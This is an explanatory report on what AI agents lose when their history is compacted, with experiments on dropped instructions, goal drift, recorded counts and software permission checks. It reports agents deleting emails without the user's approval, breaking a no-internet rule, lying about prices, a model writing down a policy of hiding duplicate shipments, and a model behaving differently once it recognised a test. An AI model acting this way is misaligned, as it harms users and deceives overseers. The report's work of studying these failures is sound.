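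## What AI agents lose when their history is summarised or cut

In the theory, the modeller decides what a player forgets. Researchers have to measure what an AI agent forgets, because it depends on how the program shortens the history and what the model puts in its summary. Experiments in 2026 found that this shortening, called compaction, often does little harm to an agent's progress on a task but removes many of the user's instructions about how to do it.

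### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's automatic compaction is a typical example. When the number of tokens in a request passes a threshold, the model has to summarise the conversation before it continues. The default threshold is 150,000 tokens, according to Anthropic, and developers can lower it to 50,000.

The service gets the summary by adding a request to the end of the history. In the default request, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules or prohibitions. Developers can replace the default with their own request.

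The service then drops everything before the summary, and the model continues with the summary as its only record of the conversation. A developer who wants to keep more can have the service pause at this point and restore recent messages or standing instructions word for word.

Anthropic now recommends a newer version in which the developer's program triggers each summary. The program can wait for a natural break, such as the end of a batch of support tickets, and the agent can keep working while the model writes the summary.

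Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps more of the user's words. According to a third-party guide, *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), it combines the summary with up to 20,000 tokens of the most recent user messages and discards the agent's replies and tool results. A short instruction would therefore remain word for word until the user had typed or pasted roughly 15,000 more words.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads its main instruction file from disk after a compaction and also re-reads up to five files. It doesn't reload its list of skills, which are stored instructions for particular jobs, and only the skills it has already used survive.

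Users can't always check what an agent has kept. OpenAI's interface returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that OpenAI says is not meant for people to read. When OpenClaw relies on Codex's own compaction, it can't show users a readable summary or a list of what Codex kept.

### Other ways to shorten a history

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods of shortening an agent's history in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. The baseline is self-summary, in which the model doing the task also writes the summary.

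Pruning, like the observation masking described earlier, replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder. Salle and colleagues' version keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar feature that clears the oldest results first. By default, it starts clearing at 100,000 tokens and keeps the results of the last three tool uses. Pruning doesn't touch the user's messages, so it can't remove an instruction. But the rest of the history keeps growing, so a long task eventually needs a summary as well, and Salle and colleagues combined pruning with summarisation.

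Another method saves the complete history to a file before the model summarises it. The summary includes the file's location, so the agent can look up anything missing. According to UK AISI, Inspect has a lighter version that warns the model shortly before a compaction so it can save its own notes.

Salle and colleagues also tried two methods that discard more than the baseline. In one, the program deletes most of the model's written reasoning before asking for the summary. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, writes the summary.

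Developers can also train a model to summarise, though Salle and colleagues didn't do this in their comparison. They report that Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model on long tasks in which the model has to write summaries and continue from them. A system called ReSum trains a separate summariser, then trains the agent to work from its summaries.

### What happens to task scores

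Salle and colleagues gave their agents three kinds of long task. In PaperBench, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an existing command-line program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. To limit the cost, they used three papers, two programs and six combinations of small model and test, and ran each twice in every condition.

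They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history an average of 28 times per run, GPT-5.4 did so 15 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 five times. At the highest threshold, all three averaged two or fewer compactions. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, took fewer steps and its tools returned much shorter outputs. It rarely compacted at any threshold, so its results are of little use for studying compaction.

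Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much between runs to show an effect for any model.

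The number of compactions alone doesn't explain the fall, because GPT-5.4 got no worse even in runs with 16 or more. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and reorient themselves faster afterwards. Alternatively, models with longer windows may have had more practice in training at continuing after a compaction. The evidence for the fall also comes from only a few runs, with two attempts at each of three papers per threshold.

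The table compares the five methods on PaperBench at the 160,000-token threshold.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Self-summary with pruning | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Self-summary with a full copy on disk | No clear change | No clear change | 0.24 |
| Self-summary with reasoning removed first | No clear change | 0.43 | No clear change |
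| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method clearly beat the self-summary on any of the three benchmarks. Even the full copy on disk, which in principle loses nothing, brought no gain. Developers also can't assume that a method safe for one model is safe for another, since Haiku's summaries worked well for Claude Opus 4.6 but badly for both OpenAI models.

Agents on these tasks can forget a lot without much harm because their work is in files. An agent that no longer remembers what it wrote can open the file again, and the goal never changes. Salle and colleagues therefore call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". They cite an agent built on GPT-5 that relied on compaction and scored 70.5 on a web-research test, but 0.1 on a test whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

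### Which instructions go missing

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program or its source code into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the user's first message, which the summary replaces. OpenCode's summary prompt includes a specific request for constraints that should persist, but many summaries still left the rules out.

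| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the summaries for each rule. One of the researchers labelled 110 of them without seeing its verdicts, and the two disagreed in 21 cases. In 16 of those, Claude Sonnet 5 marked a rule as present when the researcher found it missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

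Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. The summary may therefore omit the rules, since the model can continue without them, though not correctly.

A similar pattern appeared in real work. 44 programming sessions between people and Claude Code yielded 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of the limits on what the agent could change.

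The sixfold difference rests on small numbers. The summaries lost 14 of 39 instructions about how to work and six of 96 product requirements. A model from another company judged the same summaries and found more losses overall, 24.5 per cent instead of 19, but again far fewer among the product requirements. An agent can also recover some product requirements from the code. If it forgets that it had to add a warning message, it may find the message already there, but the code contains no record that the user wanted to review each phase.

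### Why retention varies so widely

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed standing instructions at a chosen point in long histories and measured how often they survived compaction. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as drafting emails but never sending them, and added each one to the first user message of 150 histories, 50 each of tool use, web research and ordinary chat. A constraint counted as retained if a reader of the compacted history could still recover it as a standing instruction. GPT-5.4 judged this, and its verdicts matched a human's in all 50 cases the researchers checked.

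The table shows the percentage of constraints that each method retained. LLMLingua-2 is a small model that shortens text by deleting individual words. Anthropic's summary request is the default one described above, while OpenClaw's has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
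| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's request | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's request | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's request | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's request | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's request | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues report an average retention of 17 per cent across all 24 figures, but the figures vary widely. The open models that wrote summaries retained 9 per cent on average, while GPT-5.4-mini retained 50 per cent, even though its histories were more than twice as long. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, so the average is a poor estimate of what the best current agents lose.

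The chat histories were also unusually hard because Wang and colleagues built each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could easily assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied. But each research history given to the open models was a single continuous task, and these models lost at least four fifths of the constraints there too.

Keeping only the last five turns removes almost any instruction given in the first message, as the theory of bounded recall predicts. The theory also allows an old fact to survive if recent moves repeat it. Wang and colleagues saw this with 126 constraints that they took from real software bug reports and feature requests, rather than inserting their own. In records of agents working on these tasks, the last five turns contained 17.5 per cent of the constraints, because some agents had restated them while working.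 The best summariser, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's summary request, retained 28.6 per cent.

This is far below the 81 per cent that Salle and colleagues found in real sessions. Part of the gap exists because many of the constraints they counted described the product, but even their instructions about how to work survived 64 per cent of the time. Much of the rest is probably due to the summarising model, because Salle and colleagues studied Claude Code sessions, while Wang and colleagues used open models for this test.

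An instruction's position also affects whether it survives. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's summary request retained 36 per cent of constraints from the first user message, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the last. When the histories were half as long, the figures were 59, 70 and 81 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the instruction and the summary request, which comes at the end. Halving the history brings an early instruction much closer to the request but hardly moves a late one. Earlier compaction might therefore make each summary more likely to keep an instruction, but it also means more summaries, any of which could lose it.

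### Losses over repeated compactions

Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that has disappeared rarely comes back. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

Some rules must have been much more likely than average to survive compaction, either because of what they required or because of which model was summarising them. A loss of 0.92 rules out of three at the first compaction means that a rule has a 69 per cent chance of surviving it. If every rule had that same chance at each later compaction, only about 2.6 per cent of the rules would remain after ten, but about 36 per cent did.

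The content of the rules explains little of this. Salle and colleagues looked more closely at 1,660 summaries and found that 77 per cent omitted the ban on copying, 79 per cent the ban on internet use and 82 per cent the demand for original work.

The models differed far more. Suppose that one model in three never loses a rule, and that the other two keep each rule 54 per cent of the time at each compaction. On average, the three would keep 69 per cent of the rules after the first compaction and about 33 per cent after ten, close to what Salle and colleagues observed. The real models were less extreme, but Claude Opus 4.6's summaries contained 83 per cent of the rules on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex's only 9 per cent.

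Combining the models also exaggerates how fast the rules disappear over a run. The two OpenAI models compacted much more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so they wrote most of the later summaries. This alone would raise the average loss in later summaries, even if no model's summaries got worse.

The three rules seem to disappear from a summary almost independently of one another, so a summary that includes one rule may still lack the others. On average, each rule was missing from about 59 per cent of GPT-5.4's summaries. If the losses were independent, 20 per cent of its summaries would lack all three rules and 93 per cent would lack at least one. The actual figures were 25 and 90 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the expected and actual shares of summaries lacking at least one rule were both 43 per cent.

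In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. Each decision was stated once, in passing. The model then summarised the conversation three times, doing more work between rounds. On average over five repetitions, 91 per cent of the decisions were intact after one round, 62 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three.

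Here the losses sped up after the first round. If 91 per cent of the decisions had survived each round, 75 per cent would have remained after three. The summaries were probably running out of space, because total compression rose from 9-fold to 31-fold. At 31-fold compression, a conversation of 23,000 characters shrinks to about 740, or 37 for each decision. The result therefore depends partly on how short the summaries were. Zahn and Chana were also arguing for their own memory system, which stores such decisions outside the context. Lack of space explains much less in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the summaries ran to several hundred tokens and had to preserve only one added constraint.

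In a companion test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters and asked the model 20 questions. It answered eight correctly and replied to the other 12 that it didn't have the information. The eight correct answers are hard to explain, because such a short summary can't hold close to 40 per cent of the facts. But the other replies point to a difference between facts and constraints. When someone asks about a missing fact, the model can respond that it is missing, but nobody asks about a missing constraint, so the model makes the usual choice, such as three retries.

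### When a missing instruction leads to a broken one

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation Yue had given for her deleted emails. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 messages (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The agent had a working delete command with no further safeguard. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it using OpenClaw's summary request. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

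The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. The instruction to wait was still in the summary in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8 per cent), and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37 per cent). In one of those 75, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten.

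Wang and colleagues ran the agent up to the compaction 20 times and continued from each of the 20 summaries with five different phrases, such as "Continue.", so the 100 sessions are not independent trials. The 25 sessions that kept the instruction came from only five summaries. No comparison group continued past 100,000 tokens without a compaction, so some of the increase could reflect the agent getting nearer the end of its task. The difference between sessions with and without the instruction is better evidence that losing it mattered.

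For their 15 constraints, Wang and colleagues measured compliance with a multiple-choice question. The model reads the history, receives a new request and picks one of two responses, only one of which respects the constraint. Since a model can pick correctly by chance, they calculate "effective retention" as

(*c* − *b*) / (*u* − *b*),

where *c* is the compliance rate after compaction, *b* is the rate when the history never contained the constraint, and *u* is the rate when the constraint comes right after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's request on tool-use histories, *c* is 60.7 per cent, *b* is 46.1 and *u* is 98.4, so effective retention is 28 per cent. Small values mean little, because methods that retained none of the constraints still scored up to 7.8 per cent.

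The model overlooked many instructions in the long text even without compaction. When it could read the whole tool-use history, with the constraint still in the first user message, it chose the right answer only 65.1 per cent of the time. A compaction that kept about a third of the constraints lowered that figure by just over four percentage points.

Compaction did more harm when the model could write freely and use tools. Wang and colleagues tested six of the constraints this way. Compliance was 73 per cent with the full history, 32 per cent after compaction and 28 per cent when the constraint had never been there. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the harm. On the constraints from real software projects, however, the model picked the right answer at least 80 per cent of the time after every kind of compaction, although at most 28.6 per cent of the constraints had survived.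 Many of those constraints may require only what an agent would have done anyway.

Salle and colleagues found only weak evidence that missing rules lead to violations on ProgramBench. In 60 runs where the agent had broken no rule before the first compaction, they checked whether it broke each rule between one summary and the next. It did so in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary lacked the rule (0.6 per cent) and in three of 1,040 where the summary included it (0.3 per cent). This difference could easily be chance. In the real programming sessions, agents violated seven of the 24 missing constraints that came up again (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had preserved (19 per cent), a difference that could also be chance.

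Losing a rule often does no harm because the agent has no reason to break it. All 26 violations on ProgramBench involved the ban on internet use. Claude Opus 4.6 also broke rules it could still read. In 10 of its 12 runs with a violation, it first broke a rule before any compaction, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps.

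## How summaries and restarts make agents act against earlier commitments

An agent can break a rule that it can still read. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, used the internet before any compaction had removed the instruction not to. Forgetting is therefore only one possible explanation when an agent acts against an earlier instruction or plan.

### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday to get a colleague's approval before publishing a report, and on Wednesday the agent publishes it without asking. Two days of emails asking for speed may have changed the agent's goal, so that it now cares more about publishing quickly, even though the instruction is still in its context. Or a summary may have left the instruction out, and the agent forgot it.

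The agent may also have re-planned from a partial record. Suppose the summary included the instruction and the colleague's approval of the report, but left out that she had seen only an early draft. The agent would then publish the report while trying to follow the instruction.

An observer can tell these cases apart by restoring parts of the lost text and running the agent again from the same point.

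| What the observer restores | Goal changed | Instruction forgotten | Re-planned from a partial record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Still publishes | Asks for approval | Still publishes |
| The fact that she saw only a draft | Still publishes | Still publishes | Asks for approval |

Restoring text in this test also gives the agent a fresh reminder, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments gpt-oss-120b obeyed recent instructions far more reliably than old ones. The observer should therefore restore the text to its original position, and also try the reminder on an agent that has not lost any text. Because models vary from run to run, a single changed outcome is only weak evidence.

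Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) uses a related test to separate lies from memory lapses. The company has agents run a simulated vending machine business, and notes that "models misremember prices all the time". It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context at the time, or if the agent's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the false one up. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and thirteen steps later told a competitor it was paying $1.00.

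Researchers can also track an agent's goal through the model's internal activity. *Goal-Drift Probes* trained simple classifiers on this activity in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as it worked through household tasks in a text game. The classifiers identified which task the agent was pursuing with 83.4 per cent balanced accuracy. They also predicted failure three steps ahead, rating a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 99 per cent of the time. Such a probe could show whether a goal is still active in the model, but not whether missing text made it fade.

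### Planners who foresee their own revisions

Economists have long studied the case in which the goal itself changes. Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered people whose preferences shift as a date approaches. Later economists called a planner naive if it chooses the plan that looks best now and ignores the revisions it will make later. They called a planner sophisticated if it predicts what it will do at each later date and picks the best plan among those it will follow.

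Jackson and Yariv's couple illustrates the difference. They plan to wait for 15 units each in two days, worth 13.35 to them today, but will end up taking 10 each tomorrow, worth 13. Suppose somebody offers them 6.6 units each today, worth 13.2, if they give up both later options. A naive couple refuses because they expect to wait for the 15, and they end up with the 10. A sophisticated couple accepts because they know they would take the 10.

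The distinction between naive and sophisticated agents also applies to agents that will forget. Suppose an agent has been told to get permission before it deletes some files. Asking now causes a delay that loses it 1 point, while asking later, at a convenient moment, loses it nothing. But if a summary drops the instruction first, the agent will delete the files without permission and lose 10 points. A naive agent waits because it doesn't expect to forget, while a sophisticated agent waits only if the chance of losing the instruction is below 10 per cent.

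To make that calculation, the agent needs some idea of how reliable its summaries are. This is hard to guess, since the share of instructions retained in Wang and colleagues' tests ranged from none to nearly all.

### Goals inferred from the record

An agent may follow its own past behaviour even when its instructions are still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, which represented one quarter, the agent bought and sold shares while receiving news and emails from stakeholders that favoured the other goal.

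Their drift score compares a run under pressure with one without it. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its available budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. They ran each setting 20 times with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A more forceful prompt that told the agent to ignore the other objective completely reduced drift significantly in every case.

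In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size and then switch to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases that counted as drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although it was sometimes slow to sell its old shares.

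Arike and colleagues then tested why a longer first phase increased drift. When they replaced that phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that agents tend to repeat patterns of behaviour in their history, but most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

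When asked at the end of each run what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini agents usually named one that matched the competing goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents never did. This suggests that GPT-4o mini's goal had changed, rather than that it had just failed to carry out the right one.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Each setting was run ten times, with profit as the goal. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models stayed at or very close to zero drift. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted further.

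The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters. Their context included the fund's full history, and the system prompt still gave the original goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and made it worse over the next ten quarters. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasoned at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so another history might have given different results.

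Models found it even harder to take over after a planned switch of goals. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had spent 32 quarters on the temporary goal and ten more after the switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others bought the right shares with each new budget but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, though an observer might equally call it an incomplete plan for the right goal.

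Past behaviour could also keep models from following new instructions. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the system prompt to tell it to lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before, but the version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched.

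In the restoration test, an agent that has already taken many steps without an instruction may keep copying those steps after the instruction returns, because they are now part of its history. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the goal had changed. The observer can avoid this by restarting the agent from the point where the instruction was lost.

A simple tendency to rank the user above the system prompt doesn't explain these results. When a user message openly contradicted the goal in the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over a history of yielding to pressure.

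These models date from 2025 and inherited full histories. A summary would remove most of the examples they could copy, but it might also state the pattern in a sentence such as "the fund now favours low-emission companies", which the model in the next stage could mistake for an instruction.

### Paying a bill exactly once

An agent that keeps its goal can still go wrong if it doesn't know what it has already done. Suppose a payment agent receives two identical reminders for one bill, restarts in between, and has to pay exactly once. If it keeps no record, it can't tell the first reminder from the second, just as the absent-minded driver can't tell which exit he has reached. It will pay twice if its rule is to pay when reminded, and never if its rule is not to pay.

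If the agent instead pays with probability *p* at each of two reminders, it pays exactly once with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is one half, which gives a 50 per cent chance of success. With more reminders, the best achievable chance falls. With ten, the best *p* is one tenth, and the agent succeeds 38.7 per cent of the time.

One stored bit, "paid" or "not paid", solves the problem, provided the agent updates it together with the payment. If the agent pays first and crashes before it updates the bit, it will pay again. If it updates the bit first and then crashes, it will never pay.

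Now suppose that a summary loses the note "paid" with probability *q* before the second reminder. An agent that pays whenever it sees no note succeeds with probability 1 − *q*. It can do better by paying only some of the time. If it pays with probability *p* when it sees no note, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − *qp*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p* − (1 + *q*)*p*²,

where the first term covers paying at the first reminder and the second covers paying only at the second. The best choice is *p* = 1/(1 + *q*), which also equals the resulting chance of success. If a quarter of notes are lost, the agent should pay 80 per cent of the time when it sees no note, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of 75. A company that minds double payments more than late ones would want a lower *p*.

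### Repeated steps and lost counts

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without extended reasoning, for both errors the payment agent could make. The model processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write a running count, the record's code and the sum of two numbers, or flag a duplicate if it had already seen the code. Some codes came back after 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps. The table gives the errors over 20 runs on one machine.

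| Error | First 200 steps | Last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a repeat from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed a repeat from 150 steps earlier | No cases | 20 of 80 |
| Missed a repeat from 300 steps earlier | No cases | 8 of 80 |
| Flagged a new record as a repeat | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

A payment agent that misses a repeat pays twice, and one that mistakes a new bill for a repeat leaves it unpaid. The model made these errors even though the whole history fitted in its context window throughout.

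The running count was more accurate at first, with no errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The model seemed to get each number from its own previous answer. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of those answers, the model kept the error in all 20 runs. When each later message also began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

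A single correction was much less dependable. In a further test with irrelevant text, Serval gave the correct count once, just after the first mistake. Of the 15 runs that made a mistake, five never recovered, four recovered and stayed right, four recovered but later went wrong again, one was right only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge. When the correct count came before every message, none of the 20 runs made a mistake. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, so the added length wasn't the reason. These results come from one small model and a very simple count, and Serval's program supplied the correct number, which an agent at work may not have.

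### The summary as a message

A summary is in effect a message from one stage of the agent to the next. The two stages normally have the same goals, so the earlier stage has little reason to deceive the later one. But it has to guess what the later stage will need, and the later stage can't go back to it for missing details.

A naive writer records only what it would need to continue the work itself, and Salle and colleagues explain the missing rules this way. A sophisticated writer expects its reader to know only what it writes down, so it also records the user's standing instructions, why the work has stopped, and which actions are finished or only started.

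The reader has to decide what an omission means. Suppose half of all users restrict deletions, and the summary mentions no restriction. If summaries keep 81 per cent of such instructions, as they did overall in the programming sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, the chance that this user set one is

(0.5 × 0.19) / (0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5) = 16 per cent.

If summaries keep only a quarter of these instructions, as in Wang and colleagues' inbox test, the chance that the user set a restriction the summary omits is 43 per cent. With the penalties used earlier, 1 point for asking and 10 for an unauthorised deletion, the agent reading the summary should ask in both cases. It could delete without asking only if summaries kept at least 89 per cent of these instructions. An explicit line such as "the user has set no restrictions" would be better evidence than silence, because a writer that includes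 it has at least addressed the question.

The statements a summary does include also vary in reliability. "I emailed the supplier" reports an action, which can be checked against the sent mail, but "The order has arrived" may be an inference from emails, and once those emails are gone, the reader can't tell that it was inferred. Serval's altered count shows how long such an error can last when the model treats its own earlier output as fact.

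An agent that reads its own earlier notes also can't assume that it was still following the user's wishes when it wrote them. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7, while running its vending machine, wrote down in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A later stage that trusts those notes will continue the practice without having to think of it, so memory that works as intended can still carry a bad decision forward.

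### Long runs that fail without forgetting

Some errors on long tasks look like forgetting but have another cause. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, from binding drift, in which the agent still has the goal but applies it to the wrong object. For example, a payment agent with binding drift might remember to pay the electricity bill but pay the neighbour's bill instead.

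Arjmandi tested the distinction on an agent playing puzzle games, with a separate program that stored its plan. Removing the stored plan raised the share of steps on which the agent abandoned the plan from 0 to 100 per cent, while binding errors stayed at zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 100 per cent figure comes from two usable runs of one game and measures departures from a plan that the agent was never shown. Binding errors could hardly occur, because ordinary code checked each action's target. The agent also completed no levels in any of the 52 runs.

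*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives more direct evidence that agents can fail for other reasons. Its agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying $2 a day and ordering stock by email. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can keep notes in three databases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in final assets over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. The model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

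Many failures began when an agent had the information it needed but misread it. The agent saw a delivery date in an email and assumed that the goods had arrived that morning. When it couldn't find them, it tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the $2 fee it was still being charged to the FBI as a cybercrime.

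Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its memory filled up. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. They conclude that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory was full. The input no longer grows at that point, so the comparison counts only against the idea that agents fail because their input keeps getting longer. Lost messages could still contribute, because the program starts dropping old ones once the memory is full, and a lost supplier address may not matter until weeks later.

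Two other findings make forgetting a less likely explanation. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never read one back, so its good runs evidently didn't depend on rereading them.

Newer agents last much longer. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models work at a steady rate throughout. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, while Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. Since these agents stay active to the end, much of the gap probably comes from how well they buy and negotiate.

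One of the newest results suggests that remembering too much can also be a problem. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the published paper about it. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

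## Ways to keep commitments, and when forgetting helps

Developers can hold an agent to its instructions without giving it a perfect memory. They can use ordinary software to store a rule and check each action against it, so the agent doesn't need to remember the rule. They can also put the rule back into the model's context, but then they depend on the model to obey it.

### Permission checks in software

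A program can hold every deletion until the user presses an approval button. The program stores the one bit that the permission goal needs, whether the user has approved, so compaction can't remove it and the agent can't change it.

Many agents run without such a check. They often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 repositories from the protocol's official registry and estimated that 90 per cent of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 popular open-source applications and toolkits that run agents, 32 don't ask for approval by default. When the researchers paired destructive tools with applications, 60.7 per cent of the pairs had no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4 per cent if the applications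 asked before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive.

Software can also enforce a written policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this in a simulated airline whose booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbade. Before each change to a booking, a short program checked the proposed action against the current database and either allowed it or rejected it with a reason. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and GPT-5.2's from 61.2 to 71.6. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests.

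Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from a single check, which blocked 161 cancellations and was right every time. Another check was right only 5 per cent of the time. Blocking a wrong action doesn't make the agent take the right one, and GPT-4o mini still failed two thirds of the tasks where a check intervened. If a check crashed, the program let the action through, which would be a poor choice for irreversible deletions.

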